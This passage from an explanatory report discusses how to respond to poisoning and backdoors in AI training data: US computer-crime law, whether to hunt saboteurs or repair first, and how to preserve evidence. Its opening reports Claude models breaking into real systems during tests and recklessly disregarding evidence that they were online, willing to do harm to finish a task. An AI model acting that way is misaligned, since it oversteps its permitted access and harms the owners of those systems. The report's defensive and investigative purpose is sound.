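Agents sometimes cause harm through recklessness, which is neither sabotage nor simple error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. A human error in configuring the tests had given the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. But Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless, meaning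 willing to do harm to finish a task. A person can be reckless too, for example by overwriting a shared dataset without checking who uses it.

### What a court would need

The main computer-crime law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, clearly covers an outsider who breaks into a developer's servers and alters the training data. It is less clear whether the law covers staff who already have access.

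The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to open those records, whatever his reason. An engineer accused of poisoning a dataset they had permission to edit could make the same defence. Narrow permissions therefore help a company in court as well as improving its security, since an engineer who gets into a folder that is closed to them has no such defence.

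Another part punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation by sending code, commands or information. The law defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data, which seems to describe poisoning well. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an administrator who had deleted his employer's files before resigning. He argued that his job allowed him to delete files, but the court held that he had no permission to cause that damage.

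A prosecutor could argue that an engineer who poisons a dataset is in the same position. The engineer's lawyer could reply that adding examples to a dataset is the engineer's job and that every original file is intact. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that settles the point. Someone who only posts text on a public website for crawlers to collect would be an even harder case, because they never log in to the developer's systems.

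An authorised employee commits a crime under these provisions only by causing damage on purpose, because the offences of causing damage recklessly or accidentally apply only to people who accessed the computer without authorisation. The prosecutor must prove this intent beyond reasonable doubt. The 75% in the Bayesian example falls well short of that standard, although it might satisfy a civil court, where a claim usually only has to be more likely than not.

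An employer can also bring a civil claim for breach of contract against an employee who broke the rules on using its systems, whatever the motive. The Chinese court's award against the ByteDance intern was for breach of contract. If an AI agent made the change, no court can convict the agent, so the case would depend on what the people who instructed or supervised it knew.

### Whether to look for the culprit before repairing the model

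The argument for repairing first is that users are exposed to the bad model for as long as it stays in service. Restoring a clean checkpoint removes the effects of poison and honest mistakes equally well, and it requires an answer only to the first of the four questions. Investigators may never be able to answer the last. When most incidents are errors, hunting for saboteurs may also discourage staff from reporting their mistakes, for fear of being accused.

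There are three main reasons to establish intent as well. A company cannot punish someone fairly without knowing whether they acted deliberately, and attackers who expect never to be identified have little to deter them. The most important reason for security is that a saboteur who planted one backdoor may have planted others, whereas a mistake has probably caused only one problem. A saboteur who still works at the company might also help with the repair and tamper with it.

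Searching for more sabotage can be worthwhile even when the probability of sabotage is far too low to justify accusing anyone. Suppose searching everything the suspect account touched costs $50,000, and an undiscovered second backdoor would cost $10 million. After the first clue in the Bayesian example, the probability of sabotage is 5.7%. If one saboteur in five leaves a second backdoor and the search would find it, the search avoids an expected loss of about $114,000, more than twice its cost.

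Such a search can be useful even after an error. When Anthropic discovered that its first review of about 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Repairs can destroy evidence if engineers delete the suspicious examples, overwrite the checkpoints or rebuild the infected machines. The company should therefore copy the data, weights, code and logs to storage that the suspect accounts cannot reach, and suspend those accounts without accusing their owners. It can still take the bad model out of service the same day. Copying large checkpoints can take many hours, but the rollback does not have to wait as long as nobody overwrites the originals.
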